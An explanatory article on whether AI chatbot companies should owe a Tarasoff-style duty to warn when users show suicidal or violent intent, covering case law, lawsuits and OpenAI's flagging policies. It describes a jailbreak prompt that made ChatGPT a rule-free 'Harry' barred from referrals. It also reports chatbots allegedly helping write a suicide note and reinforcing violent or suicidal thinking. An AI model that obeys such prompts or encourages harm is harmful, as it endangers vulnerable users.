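# Should AI chatbots have a duty to warn someone when a user is at risk of suicide or violence?

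## What therapists must do, and why the question reached chatbots

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell a person at risk, or someone able to help, about a known danger. In the United States it applies mainly to psychotherapists and goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about a psychiatric outpatient who killed a young woman in 1969. Many states now use the term "duty to protect" instead, meaning a wider obligation to take reasonable steps against the danger, such as giving a warning. Most people have neither duty. A bystander who overhears a threat may generally stay silent, because the law requires people to prevent harm they did not cause only where a special relationship exists, such as that between therapist and patient.

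Since 2025, bereaved families, legal scholars and politicians have asked whether AI chatbots, or the companies that run them, should have a duty similar to therapists'. People now tell chatbots what they might once have told a clinician. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten US adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. The question came up around the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the death of a 16-year-old, and again after the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had earlier suspended the shooter from ChatGPT without telling the police. The journalist Laura Reiley had already asked the question directly in an essay about her daughter.

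### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg was a 29-year-old public health policy analyst in Washington, D.C. She left her job in 2024 to travel, came back to a poor job market, and by the autumn was anxious and sleeping badly. Around October, according to The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), she copied instructions from Reddit and pasted them into ChatGPT. They told the model to act as a therapist called Harry, free of the usual rules for AI, and barred it from referring her to outside professionals. Her mother, Laura Reiley, summed up the last instruction as "do not betray my confidence" in RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*.

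Much of the log consists of mundane requests for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg also wrote that she had suicidal thoughts. Around early November, she wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. She was seeing a human therapist at the time. Reiley's New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), quotes Rottenberg telling Harry that she was not being truthful with that therapist, and that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to.

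ChatGPT's replies were better than one would expect from the instructions. When she first mentioned suicidal thoughts, it put professional help at the top of a list and added a safety plan, emergency contacts and 988, the US crisis line. When she named a time, it urged her to reach out to someone at once. The replies that Reiley and NPR reproduce show that it did not obey the ban on referrals, although Scripps News, in *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final...* (2025), reported that it appeared to. Some of its other advice, such as gratitude lists and breathing exercises, seems badly out of proportion to the danger. NPR reports that ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note and complied on the third request, while Reiley describes her daughter asking it to improve a draft.

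On 14 December 2024, Rottenberg called her parents and told them she was suicidal. They drove to fetch her, and she moved into their home in Ithaca, New York, where she assured them that the crisis had passed. She died on 4 February 2025. That July, her best friend asked to look at her laptop once more and found the ChatGPT log, which is nearly 1,800 pages long.

Reiley argues that an agreeable listener, always available and with no power to act, made it easier for her daughter to hide how ill she was. For example, when Rottenberg's parents asked her to draw up a daily list of things to do for herself, she returned with one that ChatGPT had generated, and it was so sensible that they took it as a sign of recovery. Reiley's argument is narrower than many retellings suggest. "Harry didn't kill Sophie," she writes, and she and her husband chose not to sue. She believes that without the chatbot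 more of the distress would have spilled over into her daughter's relationships, and that Rottenberg "might be alive today". She also told Scripps News that nobody can know whether Rottenberg would otherwise have confided in a person.

In the essay, Reiley asks whether Harry's programmers should have made it report the danger "to someone who could have intervened". She weighs this against people's freedom to make decisions about their own lives, and leaves the question open. She went further in an interview with the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, *The real-life dangers of AI therapy* (2025), saying that a stated plan with a date, unlike suicidal thoughts alone, should trigger an alert to the authorities. By 2026 she sounded less sure what form this should take. In a podcast interview with Hepburn, *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, she hoped for a second mode that an explicit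 plan would trigger, "whether that's outside help or whatever that looks like". She named privacy as the main obstacle, since many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot cannot report them.

She draws a comparison throughout with a human therapist, who "has to escalate". A lawyer told Scripps News that the law requires a counsellor to report it when a patient talks of hurting themselves or somebody else. That is roughly true in most states for danger to other people, but mostly wrong for suicide. The difference goes back to the California cases of the 1970s.

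### Tarasoff: danger to another person

The facts come from the complaints filed by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, which the courts assumed were true when deciding whether the parents could sue. Prosenjit Poddar was a voluntary outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was. Moore and two psychiatrist colleagues decided that Poddar should be in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police, first orally and then by letter, to help confine him.

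Officers detained Poddar, found him rational, and released him on his promise to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and ordered that Moore's notes be destroyed and that nobody take further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and killed her on 27 October, shortly after she returned.

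The trial court dismissed the parents' suit, but the California Supreme Court revived it twice. Its first ruling, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), framed the obligation as a duty to warn. A therapist who determines, or should determine, that "a warning is essential to avert danger" from a patient's condition must give that warning. The court also based the duty on the defendants' role in creating the danger, since the bungled attempt to confine Poddar might have driven him out of therapy.

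The California Supreme Court then reheard the case and replaced that opinion. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), it held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim against such danger". Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or someone likely to pass the warning on, calling the police, or taking other steps. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Ordinarily nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn of it, but courts had long held doctors liable to people who caught a contagious disease from a patient whom the doctor had failed to diagnose. In those cases the doctor's relationship with the patient was enough to support a duty to outsiders,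 and the majority saw no reason to treat a violent patient differently. It found no such relationship between the police and either Poddar or Tarasoff, so the officers, who also knew of the threat, had no duty to warn her.

Professional bodies led by the American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists cannot predict violence, and that their forecasts are wrong more often than right. The majority agreed that prediction is difficult but said that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that the therapists in this case had predicted correctly. It called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". Justice Mosk agreed with the outcome only because these therapists had actually foreseen the killing. He rejected liability for a danger that a therapist merely should have foreseen, since he saw no reliable professional standard for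 foreseeing it. He also doubted that the law should require more than the call to the police.

The defendants also objected on grounds of confidentiality. They argued that treatment depends on patients speaking openly, and that patients who fear exposure will not. The majority replied, in its best-known line, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." But it also said that because patients voice many threats and carry out few, a therapist should not routinely reveal them, and should disclose only what is necessary to avert danger to others, as discreetly as possible. The case went back for trial, but the parties settled, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits*, so no jury decided whether Moore and his colleagues had been negligent.

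### From one ruling to fifty state rules

Later courts expanded the duty in ways that alarmed clinicians. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* describes a Washington State case in which a hospital psychiatrist was held liable for a knee injury from a car accident that a patient caused five days after discharge. California's legislature responded with a statute in 1985. Under the current version, *Section 43.92* (2022) of the California Civil Code, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect others from a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". This is much narrower than the 1976 test, because a therapist who should have sensed danger but heard no threat is not liable. A therapist who heard a threat is also not liable if they made reasonable efforts to report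 it to both the victim and the police.

The amendment that took effect in 2013 removed the words "duty to warn" and left "duty to protect", but the legislature declared that it was changing only the name. An amendment in 2006 had made a more practical change. The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) explains that the earlier amendment made clear by implication that a therapist could meet the duty by reasonable actions other than those two notifications.

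According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* (Herbert and Young, 2002), the duty spread across much of the country in the decade or so after the ruling. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 with a permissive rule and four with neither. A permissive rule lets professionals break confidentiality to prevent serious harm and protects them from lawsuits for doing so, but does not require them to disclose anything.

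These totals vary by source. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, compare a 2012 survey that found 33 states with a mandatory duty with a 2002 survey that found 27. Part of the gap comes from states such as Alabama and Georgia, whose courts had said they would follow *Tarasoff* in a case with the right facts. Only one of the surveys counted that as a duty. The insurer Coverys lists North Carolina among four states with no duty to warn, while Johnson and colleagues list it as a state whose courts impose one.

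Even states with a mandatory duty differ on what triggers it. Most require an identifiable victim and an imminent threat, but commentators have read "imminent" as anything from a few days to several months. Johnson and colleagues cite data from San Francisco suggesting that many therapists respond to a dangerous patient by seeking involuntary commitment, although the statute directs them to warn the victim and the police. They also report that when therapists discussed a warning with the patient first, it either helped the therapy or had no effect, while warnings given without that discussion harmed it.

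### Danger to oneself

*Tarasoff* concerned danger to other people. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether it also covered suicide. Tammy Bellah had died by suicide in 1973 while an outpatient of Daniel Greenson, a Berkeley psychiatrist. Greenson had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and had recorded this in his notes. Her parents, who were spending the year in New Jersey, sued him for failing to prevent her death and for failing to tell them how serious her condition was.

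They lost outright on the second point. The judges held that under *Tarasoff* a therapist must keep a confidence unless disclosing it is necessary to avert danger to others, and that the ruling created no duty to tell parents their daughter might harm herself. The judges reasoned that requiring psychiatrists to reveal signs of suicidal tendencies in outpatients "could well inhibit psychiatric treatment".

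The parents had a valid claim on the first point. A psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide owes that patient reasonable care, and deciding whether Greenson's precautions met that standard would have required experts and a trial. The case never went to trial because the parents had sued too late, as LexPlug's *Bellah v. Greenson* notes. The judges therefore left therapists with a duty to the suicidal patient but no duty to inform the family.

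The duty to the patient is deliberately open-ended. Courts require "reasonable" or "appropriate" steps to prevent the suicide, according to CAMFT, a Californian association of marriage and family therapists, and no fixed list of steps fits every client. Those steps can include telling someone else about the risk. In *Gross v. Allen*, another Californian case, a psychiatrist argued that he had no duty to disclose because his former patient endangered only herself. CAMFT's *Don't Fumble The Information* recounts that the court upheld a verdict against him for failing to tell her new doctor about her past attempts and present risk. That disclosure would have gone only to someone treating her. Florida's law on outpatients changed much later. Its courts treated an outpatient's suicide as generally unforeseeable until the state's Supreme Court overruled that position in 2016, according to *Outpatient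 Psychiatric Treatment the Duty to Prevent Patient Suicide* (Stein, 2016).

Therapists are usually allowed to alert a patient's family. The California evidence statute quoted in *Tarasoff* lifts the privilege when a patient is dangerous "to himself" or to others and disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger. Connecticut's statutes allow but do not require therapists to disclose a serious risk of imminent injury to the patient or others, according to the Connecticut OLR's *Duty of Mental Health Professionals to Warn of Potentially Violent Conduct* (2013). The privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, also permits a provider to share information with someone in a position to help, if the provider believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the health or safety of the patient or anyone else.

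### What a therapist could have done

If Rottenberg had told her therapist in November what she told Harry, a competent therapist would have set aside the day's agenda. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said she would have taken up the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they came and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell anyone. A therapist could then have assessed the risk, agreed on a safety plan with Rottenberg, brought in her other doctors, proposed inpatient care, or asked her permission to call her parents. If she had refused, the therapist could have considered calling them anyway or starting involuntary commitment. *Mental Health Practitioners*, guidance from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, advises therapists starting a commitment to contact local police and follow state law.

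A therapist would have had to respond in some such way, and to that extent Reiley is right that a therapist must escalate. Whether to call her parents would probably have been up to the therapist. Johnson and colleagues list both places where she lived that winter, the District of Columbia and New York, as allowing but not requiring therapists to give warnings, even about threats against other people. New York also has an unusual law, the SAFE Act of 2013, that requires mental health professionals to tell county officials about patients likely to seriously harm themselves or others. Its main purpose is to keep guns from those patients, and the reports do not go to their families.

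A call in early November would have reached Rottenberg's parents about five weeks before she told them she was suicidal. After 14 December they knew of the danger but not how serious it was. They might have learned that from the chatbot's log, but not from an alert alone.

Rottenberg's actual therapist could use none of these options because, by Reiley's account, the therapist had no idea that she was suicidal. Professional skill might have drawn out the truth, but a legal duty to act on a disclosure applies only once the patient makes one. Reiley suspects that her daughter kept silent with the therapist partly for fear of hospitalisation or commitment, which a therapist's duty of care can require. Rottenberg did tell ChatGPT, which at the time had no way to pass the disclosure on. OpenAI did not add an optional feature for alerting a chosen contact until May 2026.

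## Whether the law could place the duty on a chatbot company

The rule that nobody has to prevent harm they did not cause protects companies as well as people. A court could still impose a duty on a chatbot company in two ways. It could find that the company has a special relationship with its users, as the California Supreme Court found for therapists and patients in 1976, or it could find that the chatbot helped to cause the harm. Most of the lawsuits filed so far rely mainly on causation. That argument would be little help in a case like Sophie Rottenberg's, because her mother does not think ChatGPT killed her. Her mother objects that nobody learned of the plan Sophie had typed into it. A duty to warn in such cases would require a special relationship.

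### Is a user like a patient?

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts could extend the *Tarasoff* duty to chatbot companies. In her reading, the duty falls on someone who bears responsibility for a person and has special knowledge that the person is dangerous. Chatbot companies often have such knowledge. Their automated systems already flag conversations as possibly dangerous, and OpenAI's staff have reviewed at least some of them. Lior also thinks companies have less reason than therapists to stay silent. Therapists owe their patients confidentiality under professional ethics and the law of evidence, which was one of the main arguments against any duty in 1976. No equally strict rule binds a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot.

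Lior wants to limit the duty to conversations that the automated systems flag. She concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, that a company's moderators may lack the expertise to do so, and that it will often be unclear who the victim would be. She would consider extending the duty to self-harm, in which case the company would warn the authorities or a designated relative, depending on the user's age.

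Her argument better explains why a duty would be workable than why one exists. Weak confidentiality removes an objection to warning people, but neither it nor knowledge of a threat creates a relationship. The campus police in *Tarasoff* knew about Poddar's threat, but the court held that they owed his victim no duty.

The California Supreme Court made the same point about suicide in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counselling from pastors at his church. After a suicide attempt in 1979, he told two of them that he was sorry it had failed, and he killed himself within weeks. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist or another professional, a lesser step than warning someone. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty, because foreseeing a suicide does not by itself create a special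 relationship. The earlier cases that imposed a duty involved hospitals and psychiatrists who were treating the patient. The court also feared liability would discourage people from offering informal counselling. Two justices would have recognised a minimal duty to urge Nally to get medical help, but thought the pastors had met it.

*Nally* is a serious obstacle for anyone suing a chatbot company in California, although a court could distinguish it. Pastors offer counselling as part of their religious work, and California exempts them from the licensing rules for therapists. A chatbot company sells subscriptions, keeps a record of every conversation and can change how its product responds to a suicidal user. The California Supreme Court has also since explained more about what makes a relationship special. *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018) involved a student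 who was stabbed by a classmate in a chemistry laboratory. The court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. It looked for one party who depends on the other for protection, another who controls the means of protection, and limits on how many people the duty would cover.

A chatbot company meets these criteria only in part. It has considerable control because it can read conversations and suspend accounts. Some heavy users depend on the chatbot, but it is harder to say that they depend on the company for protection when, as Reiley points out, many confide in a chatbot because it cannot report them. And since almost anyone can use the service, there is no natural limit on who would be owed the duty. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a social website owed no duty to a user who died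 after buying drugs from a dealer he met there, because the site's features were neutral and had not created the danger. A chatbot company would find it harder to call its product neutral, since the chatbot writes its own replies.

The most useful precedent for supporters of a duty is *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), which concerned Han Duy Nguyen, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who died by suicide in 2009. Massachusetts's highest court held that a university has a special relationship with its students and must take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has stated a plan or intention to die by suicide, or has attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before. Knowing only that a student has suicidal thoughts is not enough. Reasonable steps include following the university's suicide-prevention protocol or, if it has none, helping the student get clinical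 care and notifying the student's emergency contact if the student refuses. MIT won because Nguyen had told nobody there of any plan, and his known attempts came more than a year before he enrolled.

The Massachusetts test for when the duty applies would suit chatbots well. It would not require a company to diagnose anyone, and Rottenberg's message in November 2024, which named a time, would probably have counted as a stated plan. The relationship between a university and its students is harder to compare to the one between a chatbot company and its users. A university admits its students, teaches them and often houses them, while a chatbot company may know little about a user beyond an email address and their conversations. The court also did not have to consider whether a company "actually knows" something that only its software has processed.

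If a California court did extend *Tarasoff* to a chatbot company, it would have to decide how broad the duty should be. A later state statute narrowed psychotherapists' duty to threats that a patient has communicated, but it does not cover software companies. A company bound only by the 1976 ruling could therefore have a broader duty than a therapist, including for dangers it should have noticed. A court could avoid this odd result by applying the statute's limits to the company.

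### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (Edelson PC, October 2025), alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message he sent and flagged 377 for self-harm. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. The parents allege that OpenAI could have ended these conversations or sent the messages to human reviewers, but that its systems never stopped a conversation, notified them or required a referral to human help.

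The flags are weaker evidence of the company's knowledge than their number suggests. By the parents' own figures, 181 of the 377 flags had a confidence score above 50%, and only 23 scored above 90%. The software also rated the last image he uploaded, hours before he died, at 0% for self-harm risk. An automated score that no employee has read does not fit well with the "actual knowledge" that *Nguyen* requires. The better argument for the parents is that the flags formed a pattern. Dozens of them over a few weeks, from an account that the system had recorded as a child's, would have given a reviewer good reason to look at the account.

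The complaint has seven counts. Two concern ChatGPT's design and two concern failure to warn. Each pair has one count under strict liability, which does not require the parents to prove carelessness, and one in negligence. The fifth count relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The sixth is for wrongful death, which covers the parents' own loss, and the seventh is a survival action, which pursues claims their son could have brought had he lived.

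The two failure-to-warn counts concern a maker's duty to tell buyers about its product's risks, not a *Tarasoff* duty. The Raines say that OpenAI should have told users and families that people can become psychologically dependent on ChatGPT, that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, and that minors face particular dangers. OpenAI would have given this warning to everybody before anything went wrong, whereas a *Tarasoff* warning would have gone to Adam's parents once OpenAI learned that their son was in danger. The parents argue that product warnings would have led them to monitor or prevent his use of ChatGPT, so the practical effect might have been similar. But a maker owes product warnings because it sells the product, and no special relationship is necessary.

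Other parts of the complaint address the failure to alert anyone about Adam himself. The strict-liability design count alleges that OpenAI never used several safety devices, including notifying parents. The unfair-competition count comes closest to the comparison with therapists. It alleges that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology without a licence, and gave mental health services to a minor without the parental involvement that California law usually requires. A court that accepted this would have some reason to treat OpenAI less like the pastors in *Nally* and more like a clinic.

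The parents also seek damages and a court order that would require OpenAI to notify parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI would also have to verify users' ages, end conversations automatically when they turn to methods of self-harm, and submit to quarterly audits. The notification rule would go further than *Nguyen*, because suicidal thoughts alone would trigger it, but it would cover only minors and bind only OpenAI. The Raines are asking for notification as a remedy for unfair business practices, so they could win it without any court deciding that chatbot companies have a general duty to warn.

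OpenAI disputed causation in its answer, filed in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. Disputing causation is a substantial defence to a claim that the product caused his death. It would be a weaker defence to a claim based on a duty to warn, which does not depend on having caused the danger. If ChatGPT did urge him to seek help more than 100 times, that would tend to show that the danger was apparent.

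### Tumbler Ridge

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting come much closer to *Tarasoff*, because people at OpenAI had reviewed the account and discussed calling the police. In June 2025 the company's monitoring system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. According to Lior, the company said that the conversations did not meet its threshold for referring a user to the police, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

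On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). In April, Altman apologised to the community in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2026), saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". OpenAI later changed its referral policy.

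Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. According to a post their law firm published the following month (Edelson PC, 2026), the families allege that the system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning". They allege that a specialised safety team then concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the leaders overruled the team. They also allege that Van Rootselaar opened a second account and continued the same conversations, and that OpenAI again did nothing.

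The allegation that leaders overruled their staff matters most for a duty to warn. In 1976 Justice Mosk would have limited liability to therapists who actually foresaw the violence, and a safety team that foresaw it would arguably meet even that standard. The allegation also closely resembles the events at Berkeley, where the head of psychiatry halted a psychologist's attempt to have Poddar confined. But it remains unproven. British Columbia makes the same allegation in its own suit, but cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so its complaint is not independent confirmation. OpenAI acknowledges that it considered a referral and decided against one.

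Even if the families prove it, they will need to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar, and may also have to show that the company could have identified the victims. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened any identifiable person. A threat against a particular school would be more specific than that, but a general interest in shooting people would not. The exact content of Van Rootselaar's chats was still not public when Lior wrote in April.

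The families can also argue that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. Michigan Public reports that the complaint on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with catastrophic injuries, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". If that is true, OpenAI helped to create the danger, and the court would not need to find a special relationship. But the families would then have to prove how the chatbot affected a user whose chats the public has not seen.

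Thirty people who were at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on 21 September, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants damages for costs such as mental health care and a replacement school (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Bot Mutiny adds that the province also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could affect far more users than any award of damages.

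OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' suits, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The company wants the cases heard in Canada. If the judge agrees, the American case closest to *Tarasoff* could end without a ruling on whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

### Doe, Gavalas and Florida State University

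In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, the plaintiff is a living person who says that her former partner, a ChatGPT user, targeted her. She alleges that ChatGPT helped him produce fake psychological reports, which he used to harass her, and that OpenAI's safety system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account. When she reported him, OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats.

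Doe wants OpenAI to warn other people who appear in the user's chat logs, which is very close to what *Tarasoff* requires of therapists. The first count in her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), could also avoid the special-relationship problem. It alleges negligent entrustment, the claim used against someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be drunk. OpenAI restored the flagged user's account, so a court could hold it responsible for that act without deciding whether it had to prevent harm by a stranger.

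Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025. In *Gavalas v. Google*, his father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew him into a delusional world, led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport, and then encouraged him to take his own life. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior considers the case a good candidate for a duty to protect and suggests that Google could have limited Gavalas's access or alerted the authorities. The flags support her view if they concerned violence or suicide, but "sensitive content" is too vague to show what Google knew. The father's claims, like most of the Raines', concern the product's design and its lack of warnings to users.

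In a suit against OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court in Florida that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans, and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim it did not know about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had reviewed the account, but its argument that it had no duty would apply equally there.

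### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn others about a user. The most relevant early ruling came in a Florida suit over a teenager's death against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That decision concerned the company's responsibility for its product, not a duty to alert anyone.

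Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court is handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, filed one of the newest. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT did not alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's liability was still undecided on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared.

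A central dispute in those cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict product liability applies only to products. Courts have split on the same question about social media. The National Law Review contrasts a California state court that treated Facebook as more like a service with a federal court that examined a platform's features separately. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict-liability counts would fail and the families would have to rely more heavily on negligence, which requires them to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care. Lior sees it as an advantage of her approach that a duty to protect or warn falls under negligence, so it would not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

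## How conversations are flagged and who is told

OpenAI tells outsiders about some users, although no court has ruled that it must. Whom it tells depends on the kind of danger and the user's age. It may call the police about a threat to other people, and it may alert the parents of a suicidal teenager. An adult who talks of suicide gets helpline numbers and encouragement to seek help, but OpenAI tells no one else unless the user has named a contact in advance.

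### From message to decision

Software checks messages first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), the company's detection systems include classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with known harmful ones. These systems analyse both what users write and how they behave. When they flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. Software alone may not distinguish a crime novelist from a would-be attacker, because the two may type similar sentences.

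The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for more detailed review. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It tells only the user about most bans for violence.

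The account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Van Rootselaar, went through most of these stages in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said it banned the account without referring it to police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also confirmed in the letter that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

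Danger can also build up over many chats that don't look alarming individually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that are written by a separate model and kept for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests of cases spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries are meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI does not describe them as a basis for alerting anyone. Evaluators rated their factual accuracy 4.34 out of 5, which may be good enough to make a chatbot more careful but would be less reassuring in a report to the police.

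### Why the path differs for suicide

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, and that the company might refer a case to the police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It did not refer self-harm cases, citing people's privacy and the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

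Privacy cannot explain the whole difference between how OpenAI treats threats to others and threats to oneself, since a conversation about killing somebody else is just as private. The policy makes more sense as a judgement that a threat to another person justifies breaking a confidence, while a threat to oneself usually does not. American law draws a similar line for therapists, but they still owe a suicidal patient reasonable care, whereas under OpenAI's policy a suicidal user has only a chatbot and a list of places to call.

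OpenAI soon made an exception for minors. Fox News reported that, in an interview that September, Altman called it "very reasonable" to contact the authorities when young people talk seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach their parents. On 16 September, Altman's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) defended users' privacy and described conversations with AI as perhaps among the most sensitive that people have. The same post said OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT*.

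OpenAI added parental alerts later that month. A parent has to link their account to the teenager's. If the software and then human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent cannot read the conversations and learns only what OpenAI thinks they need to keep the teenager safe. Since July 2026 the company has also told parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

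The 2025 position on suicide still appears to apply to adults. The April 2026 policy provides for calling the police only over harm to others. For self-harm, it lists crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. It neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier statement about not referring self-harm cases to the police. So Sophie Rottenberg's message naming a time for her suicide would probably not lead to a police call today.

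### The referral threshold after Tumbler Ridge

In late February 2026, after Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, the company said it had tightened its referral protocol since banning Van Rootselaar's account, The Logic reported. OpenAI said that under the new protocol, it would report that account to the police. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer, so it is unclear whether OpenAI made them before or after the shooting.

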